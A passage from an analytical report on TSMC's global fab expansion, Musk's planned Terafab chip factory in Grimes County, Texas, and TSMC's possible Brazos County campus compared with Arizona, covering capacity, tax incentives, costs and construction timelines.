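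Reports differ on the number of projects under way. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (2026) gives nearly 25 fabs worldwide, while 郑 gives nearly 20. 张 gives nearly 25 projects in the article and nearly 20 plants in the transcript below it. Wei listed 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years, a total of 18 or 19. The larger number may include other projects, or someone may have misheard him. Wei said TSMC had never expanded so fast.

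The 3 nm programme has the most detailed schedule.

| New 3 nm fab | Planned volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, first new fab | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, further fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

TSMC announced the further Tainan fab in October 2026, so it expects to go from announcement to volume production in less than two years. That is much faster than the three to five years that Wei's April figures imply for a new fab. TSMC had probably prepared the site, and perhaps started work, before the announcement. It also has a trained workforce nearby and a process that already works.

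TSMC also expects to more than double its annual 2 nm capacity in 2027 and to begin risk production of A14 that year. So a lot of new capacity should arrive before Terafab could contribute much, even if Musk meets his target of volume production in 2028.

### Which shortages Terafab could relieve

Whichever input runs out first limits a fab's output, so an extra hall doesn't increase output if the machines to fill it are unavailable.

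| Possible bottleneck | What Terafab could add | When it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and cleanrooms | Land, power, water and perhaps a finished hall | Around 2029 |
| Lithography and other tools | Only machines that Musk's companies have already secured | After delivery and a long installation |
| Experienced staff | Very few at first | Probably not before the 2030s |
| Advanced packaging | Space, and possibly a packaging line | Perhaps earlier than wafer production |

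A finished hall would save TSMC the time it takes to build one. But at TSMC's second Arizona fab, volume production starts about a year after the building is finished. At that pace, if Musk handed over a hall at the start of 2028, TSMC could expect to start volume production in about early 2029 and reach full output later.

That would be too late for the 2027 shortage and later than all four of the new 3 nm fabs, but about two years ahead of TSMC's own proposed fab in Brazos County. The main attraction of Terafab's building is therefore an earlier start in Texas. TSMC would lose most of that advantage if it rented only land and built its own fab there.

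The supply of chipmaking machines seems to have tightened during 2026. In July, Huang said TSMC did not foresee any bottlenecks to its expansion because it booked tools well in advance. In October, he again stressed early planning but acknowledged that equipment was in short supply. Business Next's expert, 吳金榮, also says ASML cannot meet demand for its EUV machines. Memory makers now use these machines too, so TSMC is competing for them with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron as well as Intel.

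Terafab would make this worse, since each machine that ASML sends to Grimes County is one that it can't send to Tainan or Arizona. But Musk has said that ASML and other suppliers will speed up his orders. If his companies have secured delivery dates that TSMC could not get, they could bring those machines to a joint project, which would give TSMC a much better reason to join than an empty building would.

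A hall might not need many EUV machines. If one machine can serve about 8,000 wafers a month, as assumed earlier, a hall that started 20,000 a month would need at least three, along with hundreds of other tools. An analyst on TSMC's July call mentioned that ASML had just announced plans to expand EUV production for 2028. If the machines become easier to buy around 2028, buildings could limit capacity more than machines do at about the time Terafab might have a building ready.

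Terafab has no experienced production workforce to lend. Wei's operating condition would require TSMC to supply the staff itself, when it also needs them to start up nearly 20 other plants. TSMC did not describe staffing as a limit in October, so it's hard to know how serious this problem is. But its Arizona project lost a year partly because it lacked skilled workers, and sending engineers to Texas could delay a fab elsewhere. Terafab's plan to hire engineers from Taiwan would increase the competition for them.

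An outside company could probably help soonest with packaging. Packaging requires less demanding lithography than making the processors, and TSMC already lets others do part of the work. According to 吳金榮, it has signed a deal worth about $2 billion with GlobalFoundries, mainly for silicon interposers. An interposer is a slab of silicon with fine wiring that connects the processor to the memory beside it. A process of around 65 nm can make one, so TSMC can outsource this work without revealing much about its newest nodes.

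TSMC's packages are also getting larger. It now mass-produces packages with five times the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and it is developing packages with nine and 14 times that area. Larger packages take up more packaging capacity, so demand for that capacity can grow faster than the number of finished products. Musk wants a packaging line at Terafab anyway. But TSMC has not said that it is discussing packaging there, and GlobalFoundries has decades of manufacturing experience that Musk's companies lack.

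Terafab's early output would also be tiny by TSMC's standards. The trial output of 3,000 wafers a month expected in 2029 is about 0.2% of the wafers TSMC's fabs started each month in 2024. That percentage understates the value of Terafab's output, because leading-edge wafers are worth far more than average, but 3,000 a month would hardly affect an industry-wide shortage. Terafab would have to make tens of thousands of wafers a month to matter much to TSMC's other customers.

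### Why the shortage might not last

Wei told analysts that expensive components and economic uncertainty were hurting sales of consumer and other price-sensitive products, and that TSMC had been "prudent in our business planning going into 2027". Memory has become so expensive that phone makers are raising prices, which could reduce orders for the 2 nm and 3 nm chips in their phones.

Weak phone sales would not free up much capacity, though. Smartphone chips brought TSMC about $9.8 billion in the third quarter. If that fell by 10% and TSMC could move all the affected capacity to high-performance computing, revenue from high-performance computing would rise by only about 3%, which wouldn't close a gap that Wei described as large. Smartphone revenue rose by 10% from the second quarter to the third, although new phones usually come out at that time of year.

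A fall in AI spending would matter much more, and investors were worrying about one on the day of the results. SiliconANGLE's *TSMC posts strong third-quarter results, but shares drop amid AI selloff* (2026) reports that TSMC's American-listed shares fell 2% despite the record profit, and links the fall to a post on X about the debts of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing. Shares in Samsung and SK Hynix fell more than 8%. 박 also mentions fears of higher interest rates and doubts about whether AI companies could keep paying for so much infrastructure.

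This was probably not a reaction to TSMC's results. Taiwan's share index closed down 3.41% that day, but the headlines in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) show that it had already lost more than 1,500 points in the morning, before Wei spoke. In overnight trading, TSMC's American shares also recovered most of an early loss as details of the results came out. Still, the investors' concern was relevant to TSMC, because if companies like CoreWeave can't borrow, they will buy fewer processors, and Nvidia will then order fewer wafers from TSMC.

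Some people in the industry share this worry. According to 吳金榮, Intel's Tan and Hock Tan, the chief executive of the chip designer Broadcom, said at a forum held by the bank DBS that funding for AI might run short. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but he said in July that he was "not very sure" whether there would be a dip before then. A short dip could do a lot of damage if it came just as several new fabs opened.

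A fab's costs barely fall when it stands idle. Suppose its equipment costs $15 billion and the owner spreads that cost over five years, or $3 billion a year. If the fab processes 40,000 wafers a month, the equipment adds $6,250 to the cost of each wafer. At half that volume, it adds $12,500.

TSMC could pay for its own building, so its best reason to want someone else's is the risk of overbuilding. If Musk owned the building and demand collapsed, he would bear part of the loss. But the tools usually cost much more than the building, so TSMC would still carry most of the risk if it bought them. TSMC would be much better protected if Musk also paid for the tools or guaranteed to buy a certain number of wafers, although such a guarantee would be weakest in a slump.

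### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful thing to know would be whether TSMC is short of cleanrooms or of machines to put in them. Terafab's building would be valuable if TSMC had machines in storage for lack of space, but would offer little if TSMC already had finished cleanrooms standing empty. TSMC does not publish this, but toolmakers sometimes tell investors when customers' buildings aren't ready for deliveries.

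TSMC's 2027 capital budget should provide another clue. It may come in January 2027, since the company announced its first 2026 budget in mid-January. A budget of $85 billion or more would suggest that TSMC can still find enough space for new equipment. If the budget is much lower and management blames slow tool deliveries, another building would be unlikely to help. If it is lower because of weaker orders, that would undermine the case for Terafab altogether.

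The cloud companies' spending plans for 2027 would be a useful check on TSMC's estimate of demand, especially if they showed how much of the money was borrowed. TSMC's search for space would also be informative, because a company that badly needed cleanrooms would probably look for finished or half-finished ones elsewhere rather than wait for a site that still has to be built.

If TSMC and Musk reach a deal, the terms would show what TSMC wanted. If TSMC got a hall where it could make chips for Nvidia, AMD or Apple, that would suggest it was short of space. If the contract covered only Musk's chips, TSMC would more likely have joined to win his orders before Intel or Samsung did.

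## Would Texas offer TSMC something Arizona does not?

Texas would give TSMC more land, cheaper electricity and a second pool of workers, but probably not a cheaper or faster fab. TSMC already has a working fab, trained staff and suppliers in Arizona, and the tax break it wants in Texas is small compared with the extra cost of making chips in America. Texas makes the most sense for fabs that TSMC would open in the 2030s, when its Arizona campus may be filling up.

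### The plans for Texas

On the October call, Wei said TSMC was looking beyond Arizona because its American customers had requested capacity and the US government was helping, 黃 reports. Wei doesn't seem to have explained what the help was. In July he had said TSMC got government support "although we don't announce it", according to TSMC's transcript. The company had sent teams to evaluate Texas, but Wei said it was still considering the plan, according to ABC News.

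This search is separate from the Terafab talks, although Wei brought up both in the same answer. TSMC could build its own campus in Texas, run part of Terafab, do both, or do neither.

Reports of a Texas campus came out at the end of September. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Texas Expansion That Could Top US$265B* (2026) relayed a story from Taiwan's Economic Daily News about a second American site, whose scale might exceed TSMC's total pledge to Arizona. Two days later, Stan's *TSMC eyes a multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips* (2026) put the cost of each Texas fab at $20 billion or more.

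Sherman, a city north of Dallas, was the first possible location to emerge. *TSMC's next US chip plant could land in Sherman* (Wang, 2026) reported that Texas development documents described a $45 billion plan for two fabs by an unnamed chipmaker. On 23 November TSMC applied for a tax break on a $22.6 billion project in Brazos County, which surrounds the university town of College Station. The Sherman plan works out at $22.5 billion per fab, almost exactly the Brazos figure, so the unnamed company may have been TSMC comparing sites, though the match is weak evidence because leading-edge fabs cost roughly that much whoever builds them.

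The Brazos application covers one or more fabs for logic chips at 2 nm or beyond, according to GeekRadar's *Why a Texas school district has a say* (2026). Downing adds that the plan includes a mask shop and $14 billion of tools, most of them budgeted for 2030, and that production would start in 2031. TSMC expects the project to create more than 9,800 construction jobs and over 2,000 permanent jobs with average pay of about $133,000, according to 謝's *台積電向德州遞租稅優惠申請 擬投資7100億設新晶圓廠* (2026).

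TSMC said it had not made a final decision and had filed the papers partly to be open with local people, 謝 reports. It was still considering Arizona. *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings* (Mencinger, 2026) describes Arizona as "on the back burner" for further expansion, a stronger claim than TSMC made. That description applies only to fabs beyond those TSMC has already promised the state.

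### What TSMC already has in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Phoenix fab in May 2020 as a $12 billion project that would make 20,000 wafers a month from 2024. The fab reached volume production at the end of 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement, at around 10,000 wafers a month. Since then TSMC has raised its pledge several times, most recently in July 2026, when it added $100 billion for a total of $265 billion.

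| Arizona fab | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | Since the end of 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm and 1.6 nm | 2029 |
| Fourth to sixth | Not settled publicly | About 2030 |
| Later fabs | 2 nm and below | No date |

TSMC first planned to open its second Arizona fab in 2026, then in 2024 delayed it to 2028. In January 2026 it moved the date up to the second half of 2027, and by October it was aiming for the third quarter of that year, still almost five years after it announced the fab in December 2022. Starting construction of a Texas fab in 2027 and production in 2031 is therefore a believable but not quick schedule, since it would take about as long as the first two fabs in Arizona.

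It is uncertain how many wafer fabs TSMC will build in Arizona. Its plan there is often given as ten wafer fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. Before July the plan had six wafer fabs. Wei then told analysts that the extra $100 billion would pay for "four or more" additional fabs, and confirmed when asked that this included packaging plants, so the total could be fewer than ten wafer fabs. He declined to give a firm schedule for the new spending, saying the timing would depend on the market and on customers.

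TSMC's first Arizona site covers about 1,100 acres. In January 2026 TSMC paid $197 million for roughly 900 acres nearby, for a total of about 2,000. GeekRadar reports that the zone for the proposed Texas tax agreement covers 3,232 acres, about 60% more than the Arizona total. A single fab wouldn't need nearly so much land, so TSMC probably wants room for a large campus, though some of the land may be a buffer around the plant or space for suppliers.

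According to the Texas application, TSMC is also considering a new parcel in Arizona. It would have little need for more land there if its 2,000 acres had plenty of space left, which suggests that the existing land is already committed and that Texas is competing for whatever TSMC builds after the $265 billion programme. But the application isn't a neutral account. Texas law requires the state to find that the tax break is a compelling factor in a competitive choice of site, so every applicant has a reason to describe an attractive alternative elsewhere.

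### How the two states compare

| What a fab needs | Phoenix, Arizona | Brazos County, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | About 6 cents, on a largely separate state grid |
| Water | City supply, partly from the Colorado River | Probably groundwater or the Brazos River |
| Skilled labour | TSMC's own trained staff, with Intel nearby | Texas A&M University, and chip workers in other cities |
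| Suppliers | Firms that already serve TSMC | Many in the state, few of them local |
| Permits | Established for the existing site | A new process with new officials |
| Tax relief | Reductions for factories in foreign trade zones | A ten-year limit on part of the school tax |
| Customers | Closer to California's chip designers | Closer to new server factories |

The electricity prices are rounded official averages for industrial customers in 2024. A fab drawing 200 megawatts continuously would use about 1.75 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a price difference of two cents per kilowatt-hour would save it $35 million a year. That is useful but small for a project of this size, and a single long power cut could wipe out years of savings. In February 2021, a winter storm cut power to Samsung's older plant in Austin. The plant took more than a month to recover, and Samsung put its losses at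 roughly $270 million to $360 million. Texas has since made its power plants better prepared for cold weather, but its grid still has few connections to the rest of the country that could help in an emergency.

Phoenix has the better-known water problem because the Colorado River has been running short for years. TSMC is building a recycling plant there that should let it reuse about 90% of its water from 2028. Brazos County gets more rain, but water could still be a problem there. A local television station has asked what the project would mean for the region's groundwater (Darko 2026, *TSMC eyes Brazos Valley for new chip factory*). Residents have reason to ask, because local cities and the university were already fighting plans to pump water from the area to faster-growing parts of Texas. TSMC could probably build a recycling plant in Texas too, so water is more likely to add cost and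 delay than to rule out the site.

Arizona is much stronger on labour. After the delay at its first fab there, TSMC now has a local team with experience of getting a fab running. Texas has 57 chip facilities and more than 47,000 chip workers, according to Texas Standard's *Texas’ bite of the microchip industry is growing*, but most of those workers are around Dallas and Austin, and many make older kinds of chips. Texas A&M would supply graduates locally, though a new graduate still needs a year or more of training to be much use in a leading-edge fab. TSMC would also be competing for workers with Terafab in the next county.

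Arizona also has the advantage in suppliers for now. Linde and Air Liquide produce gases for TSMC's Phoenix site, and Amkor, an American chip-packaging company, is building a plant nearby. In Texas, Applied Materials makes chipmaking tools in Austin and GlobalWafers makes silicon wafers in Sherman. TSMC could buy from both wherever it built, because tools and wafers can be shipped long distances. Very pure gases are harder to move in bulk, so TSMC would need new gas plants in Brazos County.

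It is harder to judge whether permits would be easier to get in Texas. In a speech in January 2025, Wei complained that the first Arizona fab had taken at least twice as long as one in Taiwan because every step needed a permit. Local rules didn't cover this kind of factory, so TSMC hired experts who helped draw up 18,000 rules, at a cost of $35 million. A Texas county could reuse much of that work, but its officials would still have to learn the rules. Air quality permits might be easier to get in Texas, because the Phoenix area exceeds the federal ozone limit and new industrial sources of pollution there face stricter limits.

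A year's output of processors would fit into a modest number of cargo planes, so being near customers matters less than it sounds. Texas Standard reports that Nvidia and Wistron, a Taiwanese manufacturer, plan two facilities in Fort Worth. But wafers from Brazos County would first have to go to a packaging plant, and most of the plants that package advanced AI chips are still in Taiwan.

### What the Texas tax break is worth

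TSMC has applied to a Texas programme that limits the property tax school districts charge for daily operations, but not the separate tax they charge to repay debt. For ten years, from 2032 to 2041, College Station's school district would tax eligible property at half its value. GeekRadar reports that the state comptroller estimates TSMC would pay $405.2 million in operating taxes over 20 years with the limit and $759.3 million without it. The saving of $354.1 million is 1.6% of the planned investment and averages about $35 million for each year of the limit.

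TSMC easily qualifies for the state's JETI incentive. In counties of up to 750,000 people, the program's minimum requirements are no higher than 50 jobs and $100 million of investment, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Texas Jobs, Energy, Technology and Innovation (JETI)*. Brazos County has about 250,000 people. The comptroller has recommended the application, and the school district has scheduled a public hearing for 10 December, according to KXXV's *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive* (2026). The governor and the district must both approve it. The county is also considering its own tax break, 謝 reports.

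However, the $354 million is a saving relative to normal Texas taxes, so it doesn't show that Texas would be cheaper than Arizona. Arizona has its own property tax reductions, and the city of Phoenix agreed in 2020 to spend about $200 million on roads, water and sewers for the site. Texas property taxes are fairly high, so the programme partly removes a disadvantage of building there. But Texas has no ordinary corporate income tax, while Arizona charges 4.9%.

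Texas could also offer cash. It gave Samsung a $250 million grant for $4.73 billion of investment at Taylor, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Announced TSIF Public Listing*. The same proportion of TSMC's $22.6 billion would be $1.2 billion, more than three times the school tax saving. But the legislature has put only a little over $1.5 billion into chip incentives since 2023, according to *Texas’ bite of the microchip industry is growing* (Cobler, 2026). TSMC is therefore unlikely to get $1.2 billion without new money from the state.

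### The cost of making chips outside Taiwan

In July TSMC forecast that new overseas fabs would lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points in the early years and 3 to 4 points later. At the revenue it expects for 2026, about $176 billion, that would be $3.5 billion to $5.3 billion a year at first and $5.3 billion to $7 billion later. These figures include Japan and Germany as well as Arizona, and part of the cost would come from ramping up a new fab anywhere, but they are far larger than anything Texas has offered.

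Much of the extra cost comes from construction. Huang said in January 2023 that a fab's buildings and facilities could cost four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan. Tools cost about the same everywhere, so the gap for a whole fab is smaller. In the Brazos plan, tools cost $14 billion and everything else costs $8.6 billion. If everything else cost a quarter as much in Taiwan, the same fab would cost about $16.2 billion there, and the Texas fab would be 40% more expensive. TSMC has probably become better at building in America since 2023, so the real gap may be narrower.

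Customers pay for some of this. On the October call, Wei said TSMC's prices depend on where it makes a chip and with which technology, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*. TSMC doesn't publish the difference, but Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost her company between 5% and 20% more than the same chips from Taiwan. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, had earlier put the extra cost of American production at 50% or more. Chang meant the manufacturer's cost and Su meant the buyer's price, so both could have been right at the time, with TSMC covering the difference from its margin. TSMC's Arizona subsidiary made its first profit in 2025, which suggests the most pessimistic forecasts were wrong.

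None of this obviously favours Texas. Wages and building costs differ much less between two American states than between America and Taiwan. A second campus would also need its own gas plants, stocks of spare parts and specialists who repair unusual faults, whereas factories on a bigger Arizona campus could share them.

### What Washington and Taipei want

In August 2025 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imported chips, with an exemption for companies that built in America. Under a trade agreement with Taiwan in January 2026, a Taiwanese company building new American capacity can import up to 2.5 times that planned capacity free of the special chip tariffs. Once it has finished building, the limit falls to 1.5 times. If TSMC were building fabs for 50,000 wafers a month, it could import the equivalent of 125,000 a month during construction and 75,000 afterwards.

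This gives TSMC a good reason to keep building in the United States, but the formula applies equally to fabs in Texas and Arizona. American tariffs have also changed so often that TSMC would be unwise to base its choice of a site for 2031 on them.

A federal tax credit could matter more. A 2025 law raised it to 35% of what a company invests in a chip factory, as long as construction begins by the end of 2026. On $22.6 billion, the credit could be worth up to $7.9 billion, about 22 times the saving on school taxes. Construction in Texas is planned to start in 2027, so the fab would probably miss the credit unless Congress moves the deadline or TSMC starts qualifying work within weeks. A new site in Arizona would have the same problem, but fabs on the existing campus might not, because the tax rules can treat several connected factories as one project. The credit is potentially the biggest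 financial difference between the two states, and it favours the land TSMC already has in Phoenix.

Taiwan's government has the opposite worry. Many Taiwanese believe the world's dependence on their fabs helps to deter a Chinese attack, and opposition politicians accuse the government of letting Washington hollow out the industry. In January the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he wanted to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, replied in February that this was impossible. Wei tries to satisfy both sides. When he announced the extra $100 billion for Arizona, he immediately went on to mention the 13 plants TSMC is building in Taiwan.

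TSMC needs Taipei's approval for large investments abroad. Officials said in late 2025 that they would apply an "N-2" rule, under which overseas fabs must stay two generations behind the most advanced process in Taiwan. How much this restricts TSMC depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC plans to start making A14 chips in Taiwan in 2028 and 2 nm chips in Arizona in 2029. If officials count only full nodes, 2 nm will then be one generation behind A14, which would break the rule. If they also count A16, the 1.6 nm process between the two, 2 nm will be two generations behind and allowed. By 2031 the successor to A14 may be in production, so a 2 nm fab in Texas would probably comply under either count. An A14 fab there would be much harder to approve.

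### Arizona alone or a second state

The argument for staying in Arizona is that TSMC already has experience there. Its engineers have set up one fab and are equipping another, so the next one can reuse their staff, suppliers and permits. If a machine fails, specialists from the building next door can help within minutes. In Texas, TSMC would have to train a new workforce for a fab that produces nothing until 2031, and it could lose some of those people to Terafab, a short drive away. Arizona is the better choice if the main goal is to make more chips in the United States before 2030.

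The argument for a second state is that one metropolitan area can't keep absorbing fabs indefinitely. If each fab needed 2,000 staff, as the Brazos plan implies, ten would need about 20,000, and Intel and Amkor are hiring in the same region. Wei said in 2025 that about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and beyond would be in Arizona once six fabs were running, and the plan has grown since. A drought, a long power cut or a shortage of electricians in Phoenix would then affect a large part of the world's supply of these chips. A campus in Texas would spread that risk and give TSMC a second state government to negotiate with. The application may already help TSMC get better terms in Arizona, even if it never builds in Texas.

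Arizona looks like the better choice for the next few fabs, and TSMC seems to agree, since it has scheduled no Texas fab before 2031. A second state is reasonable for later fabs if demand stays high enough to fill both campuses. Buying the Brazos land and starting construction in 2027 would be much better evidence of TSMC's intentions than a tax application, which costs little and doesn't commit the company to anything.

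A campus in Brazos County would also make it easier for TSMC to run part of Terafab, because the two sites could share engineers, spare parts and gas supplies. But it would let TSMC expand in Texas without needing Musk's permission.

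## Can Musk's companies deliver a leading-edge fab?

Musk's companies can probably build a chip factory in Grimes County and make working chips there, but they are very unlikely to reach volume production in 2028, as Musk intends. They have land, money and generous tax relief, but as of early December 2026 they did not yet have a building, a settled licence for a manufacturing process, or a workforce that had run a leading-edge fab.

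### The two sites in December 2026

The main site surrounds Gibbons Creek Reservoir, which once cooled a coal-fired power plant. It is about 84 miles northwest of Houston and 125 miles east of Austin, according to CommercialSearch's *SpaceX JV Eyes New Texas Site for $55B Manufacturing Project*.

SpaceX plans more than 100 million square feet of floor space for Terafab. Fortune (2026) reports that this is over five times the size of the world's largest building, a complex in Chengdu, China. On a single level, it would cover about 2,300 acres, more than all the land TSMC owns in Phoenix. But the figure describes the completed campus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*, and much of that may never be built.

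SpaceX intends to make its own electricity with natural gas plants and large batteries. It would not have to wait for a big grid connection, but it would need turbines and air permits. It would also need to keep the supply very steady, because even a brief dip in voltage can ruin wafers.

The factory would draw its water from the reservoir rather than local wells, and SpaceX plans to treat wastewater on site, according to IMPO's *SpaceX Picks Texas Home for Massive, Multi-Billion-Dollar Terafab*. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors, 2026), a sceptical investment newsletter, notes that state water rights tied to the reservoir allow the holder to consume up to 3.2 billion gallons a year, or nearly 9 million a day. That should be plenty for the first phase. It is less clear who controls the water, because a company linked to the manager of Musk's family office bought the river pumping station.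 A tenant such as TSMC would want that settled before moving in.

Construction had barely started by early December. On 3 December, Graves (2026) reported in *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* that SpaceX had filed permits as its construction window opened. The phrase "breaks ground" in the title probably overstates the progress. SpaceX had already used it in August, when it announced the site.

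The research fab is further along. Tesla broke ground on it in April 2026 at its Austin factory, and drone footage showed foundation work by mid-year. Neither Tesla nor SpaceX appears to have announced that tools are being installed there. Musk expects the fab to cost about $3 billion and process "maybe a few thousand wafers per month". Under the arrangement he described in April, Tesla builds this plant and SpaceX builds the first phase of the large one.

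### What $16.8 billion would buy

Musk's companies and local officials have given different costs for Terafab ($16.8 billion, $55 billion and $119 billion), mostly because they were counting different amounts of construction. Terafab AI, a SpaceX subsidiary, applied for state tax relief on four phases, each able to make chips on its own. The Texas Comptroller's *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026) schedules the first phase for 2026 to 2028 and the second for 2029 to 2031.

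| Phase | Construction | Peak taxable value |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2026–2028 | $10.7 billion in 2029 |
| Second | 2029–2031 | $21.8 billion in 2032 |
| Third | Probably 2032–2034 | $21.8 billion in 2035 |
| Fourth | 2035–2036 | $17.3 billion in 2037 |

The taxable values are capefearadvisors' totals from the applications. They are lower than the construction costs, partly because equipment loses value quickly. The first phase costs $16.8 billion. If the later phases have the same ratio of cost to taxable value, the first two phases would cost about $51 billion together, and all four about $112 billion. Grimes County's *NOTICE OF PUBLIC HEARING* (2026) gives $55 billion for "the initial phases" and $119 billion if SpaceX builds additional ones. So the $55 billion most likely covers the first two phases, with spending until about 2031. Terafab AI also estimates that the second phase would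 cost $23.8 billion in one of the site's two school districts alone.

For comparison, the consultancy International Business Strategies estimated in 2023 that a leading-edge 2 nm fab with 50,000 wafer starts a month would cost about $28 billion, or $560,000 for each monthly wafer start. TSMC's original plan for Arizona, $12 billion for 20,000 wafers a month, comes to a similar $600,000, although it was for an older node.

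| Spending | Wafer starts a month at $560,000 each |
|---|---|
| $5 billion | 9,000 |
| $16.8 billion | 30,000 |
| $55 billion | 98,000 |
| $119 billion | 212,000 |

These are probably upper limits, because Terafab's budget also has to cover memory, packaging, mask making and perhaps the power plants, and building in America is expensive. A first phase of about 20,000 processor wafers a month seems more realistic. That would produce about 12 million large processors a year at 0.1 defects per square centimetre, but only about 1 million at 0.5, using the same defect rates as the earlier illustration of yield.

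Musk's first big fab, with 100,000 wafer starts a month, therefore matches the $55 billion figure rather than the $16.8 billion one. It would not be complete until about 2031 on his companies' schedule. Reaching his eventual goal of a million wafers a month would cost roughly $560 billion at the same rate, nearly five times the largest sum in any of the filings.

### What SpaceX has to do in return for tax relief

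County commissioners approved a tax agreement by four votes to one on 3 June 2026, according to KWHI's *GRIMES CO. COMMISSIONERS APPROVE FULL TAX ABATEMENT FOR SPACEX FACILITY* (2026). The agreement requires SpaceX to invest $5 billion by the end of 2030 and create 1,800 full-time jobs by the end of 2035. The company has separately said it expects 3,000 jobs from the first phase.

Even those requirements are less strict than they appear. According to capefearadvisors, SpaceX complies if it invests $4.5 billion, which is 90% of the target, and staff who transfer from Musk's other companies count as new jobs. SpaceX can also leave on 30 days' notice, though it would have to repay up to three years of the taxes it had avoided, minus what it had already paid the county. Leaving in 2026, with almost nothing built, would have cost little beyond a $10 million upfront payment, while leaving a finished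 campus could cost hundreds of millions.

In exchange, SpaceX will pay a flat $20 million a year from 2027 to 2036 instead of county property tax on new construction. For the following 25 years, the county will refund any operating taxes it collects above $20 million.

The county's tax rate is about 0.42%, so $20 million is the normal tax on $4.7 billion of property. If SpaceX builds only the minimum, the county loses little or nothing. The deal is expensive for the county mainly if Terafab succeeds. If property on the site reaches $45 billion in 2036, the peak capefearadvisors calculates, the normal tax would be about $190 million that year.

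The state is giving SpaceX the same kind of school tax relief that TSMC has applied for. The Comptroller estimates that this will save SpaceX about $130 million on the first phase in one of the two school districts, and capefearadvisors puts the total for all eight applications at $1.66 billion. Each application requires only ten jobs. The state agreement for the first phase sets a construction period from 1 December 2026 to 31 December 2028.

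The low minimums aren't evidence that Musk is bluffing, because companies usually promise as little as a government will accept, and ten jobs is the legal minimum for a county of 29,000 people. But the $119 billion is not a commitment, since Terafab AI states in its application that it will decide after each phase whether to build the next.

Many residents objected to the deal and to how quickly the county approved it. David Tullos, the commissioner who voted against it, said it felt "more like a capitulation" than a negotiation, according to KEDT's *Grimes County leaders approve tax break for planned SpaceX chip facility* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that no one from SpaceX attended a county meeting in person until the day of the vote. In KXXV's *SpaceX tax abatement deal in Grimes County draws scrutiny*, nearby residents said they had been "left in the dark" and feared losing their rural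 way of life. The complaint about haste seems fair, because the county later confirmed that it had no independent economic or feasibility study, according to capefearadvisors.

A residents' group has warned of possible lawsuits, which could delay the work but probably wouldn't stop it. By December the concerns had become more practical. *SpaceX TeraFab project brings growth to Navasota and Grimes County* (Graves, 2026) describes questions about roads, housing and infrastructure. SpaceX has promised its own emergency crews, but it will also need housing for thousands of construction workers. If TSMC goes ahead in neighboring Brazos County, it will need almost 10,000 more workers from 2027.

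### How long other new fabs have taken

Musk's 2028 target is hard to reconcile with his companies' own filings. Texas values property on 1 January each year, and the filings show about $176 million of taxable property in 2027, $4.2 billion in 2028 and $10.7 billion in 2029. Most of the first phase's equipment would therefore probably arrive during 2028. Engineers need months to install and test it, and the first wafers then take about three months to process. On this schedule, the fab could produce a few chips by the end of 2028, but volume production could not start until at least 2029.

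Other companies' projects suggest an even later date.

| Project | Construction began | First target for production | Result or later plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | 2021 | 2024 | End of 2024 |
| Samsung, Taylor | 2022 | Second half of 2024 | Volume production expected in 2027 |
| Intel, Ohio | September 2022 | 2025 | 2030 or 2031 |
| Rapidus, Japan | September 2023 | 2027 | Pilot line opened in April 2025 |
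| Terafab, first phase | December 2026 | 2028 | |

Rapidus is the closest comparison to Terafab because it is also a newcomer using another company's process. A group of Japanese companies founded it in 2022 with heavy government support. It licensed 2 nm technology from IBM and sent about 150 engineers to New York State to learn it. Its pilot line started 19 months after construction began, and Rapidus announced working transistors three months later. At the same pace, Terafab would process its first test wafers in mid-2028 and reach volume production in the first half of 2031.

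Rapidus, a new company, went from bare ground to working transistors in less than two years, which is one encouraging sign for Musk. But a few working transistors don't show that a fab can make large processors at a good yield. Rapidus had also spent a year preparing with IBM before it started building, whereas Terafab's agreement with Intel still lacked its main terms in May 2026.

Intel's Ohio project is less similar. Intel announced two fabs there in January 2022 for $20 billion, but in February 2025 it postponed the first to 2030 or 2031 to save money and match construction to demand. It already had trained staff and its own process. Musk faces different problems, because SpaceX had about $105 billion in cash after a bond sale in June, capefearadvisors estimates, of which it has promised to keep $25 billion in reserve, and his companies would buy the chips themselves. Ohio is therefore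 weak evidence about whether Musk's engineers can make a fab work, but it does show how readily a company slows a fab when the business case weakens, even after groundbreaking and years of work.

TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan, is a more favourable precedent. It went from the start of construction to volume production in 32 months, with crews working around the clock. At the same pace, Terafab would reach volume production in August 2029. But Kumamoto makes much older kinds of chips, and TSMC had already made them elsewhere for years.

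### Tools, engineers and a process

The supply of EUV machines probably won't prevent the first phase. If one machine can serve 8,000 wafers a month, as assumed earlier, 30,000 wafers a month would need four machines. ASML sold 44 in 2024. The Comptroller quotes a press report in which ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said he had discussed Terafab with Musk and found him "very serious", but neither side seems to have published an order. The fab also needs hundreds of other machines, and a single late one can hold up the whole line.

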